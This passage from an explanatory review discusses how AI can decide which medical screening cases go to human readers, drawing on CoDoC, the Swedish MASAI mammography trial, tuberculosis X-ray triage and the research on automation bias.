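| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
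| Ordinary double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it cut human work by two thirds and slightly improved both sensitivity and specificity. When it deferred to a single radiologist, it saved far more work but found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than ordinary double reading. A clinic could choose other settings, but the number of readings followed from the chosen balance of errors, with no cap imposed.

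CoDoC models clinicians' errors only as an average at each AI score, but it still worked for radiologists who were not in its training data. Sensitivity, specificity or both improved for every one of them, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 points in specificity.

The radiologists read these mammograms between 2012 and 2015 as part of their ordinary work, and none was given a list of deferred cases. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the system's medical settings as hypothetical. The test therefore shows that the radiologists' past answers would have fixed many of the AI's mistakes, but not that radiologists would give the same answers if the system were running.

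### Screening with fewer readings

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured what radiologists do when AI changes their workload. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

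Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 80,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed all 105,915 women in the analysis. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

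| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| **First 80,000 women** | | |
| Human readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| **Whole trial** | | |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the saved work. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI arrangement may have missed fewer cancers, but the trial doesn't rule out a small increase.

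In MASAI, coverage was zero because a radiologist read every mammogram. The software only selected mammograms for a second reading, using a fixed threshold on its score, and did not model the radiologists' mistakes. The number of second readings had no cap, but the scores were calibrated to divide mammograms into equal tenths, which kept the share of second readings close to 10%. The 44% saving is in the number of readings, so the saving in hours could be larger or smaller.

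The extra cancers found are harder to explain by triage alone. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so dropping most second readings should have lowered detection. But detection rose from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000. The software also advised the radiologists by showing them a risk score for every mammogram and marking suspicious areas on the 30% with the highest scores. They were told to recall the top 1% of women unless the software was obviously wrong. This advice probably accounts for the extra cancers found, but the trial had no group that used triage without the advice.

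Detecting some of the extra cancers may not have helped patients. Of the 41 extra cancers in the first analysis, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. The results may also depend on who read the mammograms. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms assigned to a single radiologist. Gommers told reporters that the trial does not support replacing staff with AI, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*.

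Letting the AI settle low-risk cases would save more work. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the ones the AI rated as high risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers found in screening would have been missed. At five or six such cancers per 1,000 women, that is roughly one missed cancer for every 7,000 women. Like the CoDoC results, these figures are calculated from past readings, and the study used a plain risk threshold with no cap.

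Other studies have one radiologist read every mammogram and use AI as the second reader, which halves radiologists' first-round readings without a deferral rule. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that in a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI did as well as two radiologists. A trial of 700,000 women at 30 British sites is now testing the same change (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

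### Review that shrinks by stages

A service can also reduce human review as experience with the AI builds up. Suppose an AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks prescriptions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then looks at a weekly sample.

The schedule acts as a cap on how many prescriptions a physician sees, but it doesn't select the ones most likely to be wrong or model the physician's mistakes.

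The early checks can support only modest claims. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, this upper limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits hold only if the physician catches every error. If a physician who approves prescription after prescription notices only half of the errors, the limits double.

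### Does modelling the reviewer beat a threshold?

The MASAI trial saved 44% of readings without using any estimate of the radiologists' accuracy. It is the best evidence that AI can save reviewers' time, but it isn't evidence that a learned deferral rule is better than a threshold.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with "threshold search", which tries many pairs of cut-offs on past cases and keeps the pair with the best combined result. Both methods use the clinicians' past opinions, but CoDoC also smooths its estimates. The two gave nearly identical results when there were many past cases. CoDoC did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning because it handles small samples better, where chance strongly affects which cut-offs look best. The comparison left out Chow's rule, which doesn't use the clinicians' past opinions, so we can't tell from it how much those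 opinions helped.

A second test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. Five commercial programs each decided who should have a laboratory test. CoDoC improved the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with no significant loss of sensitivity, and a radiologist read one in every three or four X-rays. CoDoC did not improve the other two programs, which were the most accurate.

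Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two programs. They let the system defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges and fitted the ranges to the test cases, which real systems can't do. Even this rule barely improved on the two programs. So when an AI is much better than the radiologists, its confidence score may contain too little information to pick out the films they would read better. A rule that examines the X-ray itself might still find some, because radiologists can find one film easy and another hard even when the AI gives both the same score.

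Modelling the reviewer should help most when people and AI are good at different things. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the AI was better at recognising early scarring of the liver. A decision model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

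A direct test would assign reviewers at random to a learned rule or a confidence threshold, with both rules deferring the same number of cases. It would have to be large, because individual scores in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment varied by about 12 points around the average. Detecting a 2-point difference between two such groups usually takes about 580 people in each. If people handled only a sixth of the cases, a 2-point gain on those cases would raise the whole system's accuracy by about a third of a point.

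### Advice on every case

A service can also show the AI's answer to a person who decides every case, instead of dividing the cases between the AI and people. This satisfies laws such as the British rule that a person must sign each X-ray report. It also avoids selective feedback, since people give an opinion on every case and not only the deferred ones. MASAI is the strongest evidence for this approach, because the radiologists who saw the software's scores and marks found more cancers.

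The evidence against it concerns how people use the advice. Mitchell and colleagues review research showing that people accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own. They also cite evidence that extended use of automation weakens the skills needed to catch its mistakes. Experienced people may make the opposite error. According to the liver study, presenting AI results can bias radiologists, while senior ones may put their own judgement first. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians to work with AI on diagnosis, argues that because language models now diagnose so well on their own, poor collaboration may be a key obstacle to using AI for diagnosis.

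Hemmer and colleagues' figures show when advice is likely to help. Suppose a person adopts the AI's answer on a fifth of the photographs, whether it is right or wrong. On random photographs, the person's accuracy would rise from 67.1% to 68.8%, because the AI is more accurate than the person. On the photographs that the AI passed to the person, accuracy would fall from 84.5% to 79.6%, because there the person is more accurate. Advice therefore does the most harm on the cases that a good deferral rule sends to people, unless they can tell when the AI is wrong.

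Giving reviewers advice on every case also doesn't solve the problem when they lack time to read every case. If radiologists can read only 200 of the day's 1,000 films, the service must still choose which 200, and either the AI decides the other 800 or they wait. Advice could make each reading faster, but radiologists would have to read five times as fast to cover all 1,000 films.

The two approaches can be combined, as in Zhang and colleagues' system for several experts, where a deferral rule chooses which films people review and the AI advises on them. The timing of the advice matters. MASAI's radiologists looked at each mammogram before they saw the marks on suspicious areas, which should make a wrong mark less likely to sway them. But they could see the software's risk score from the start.
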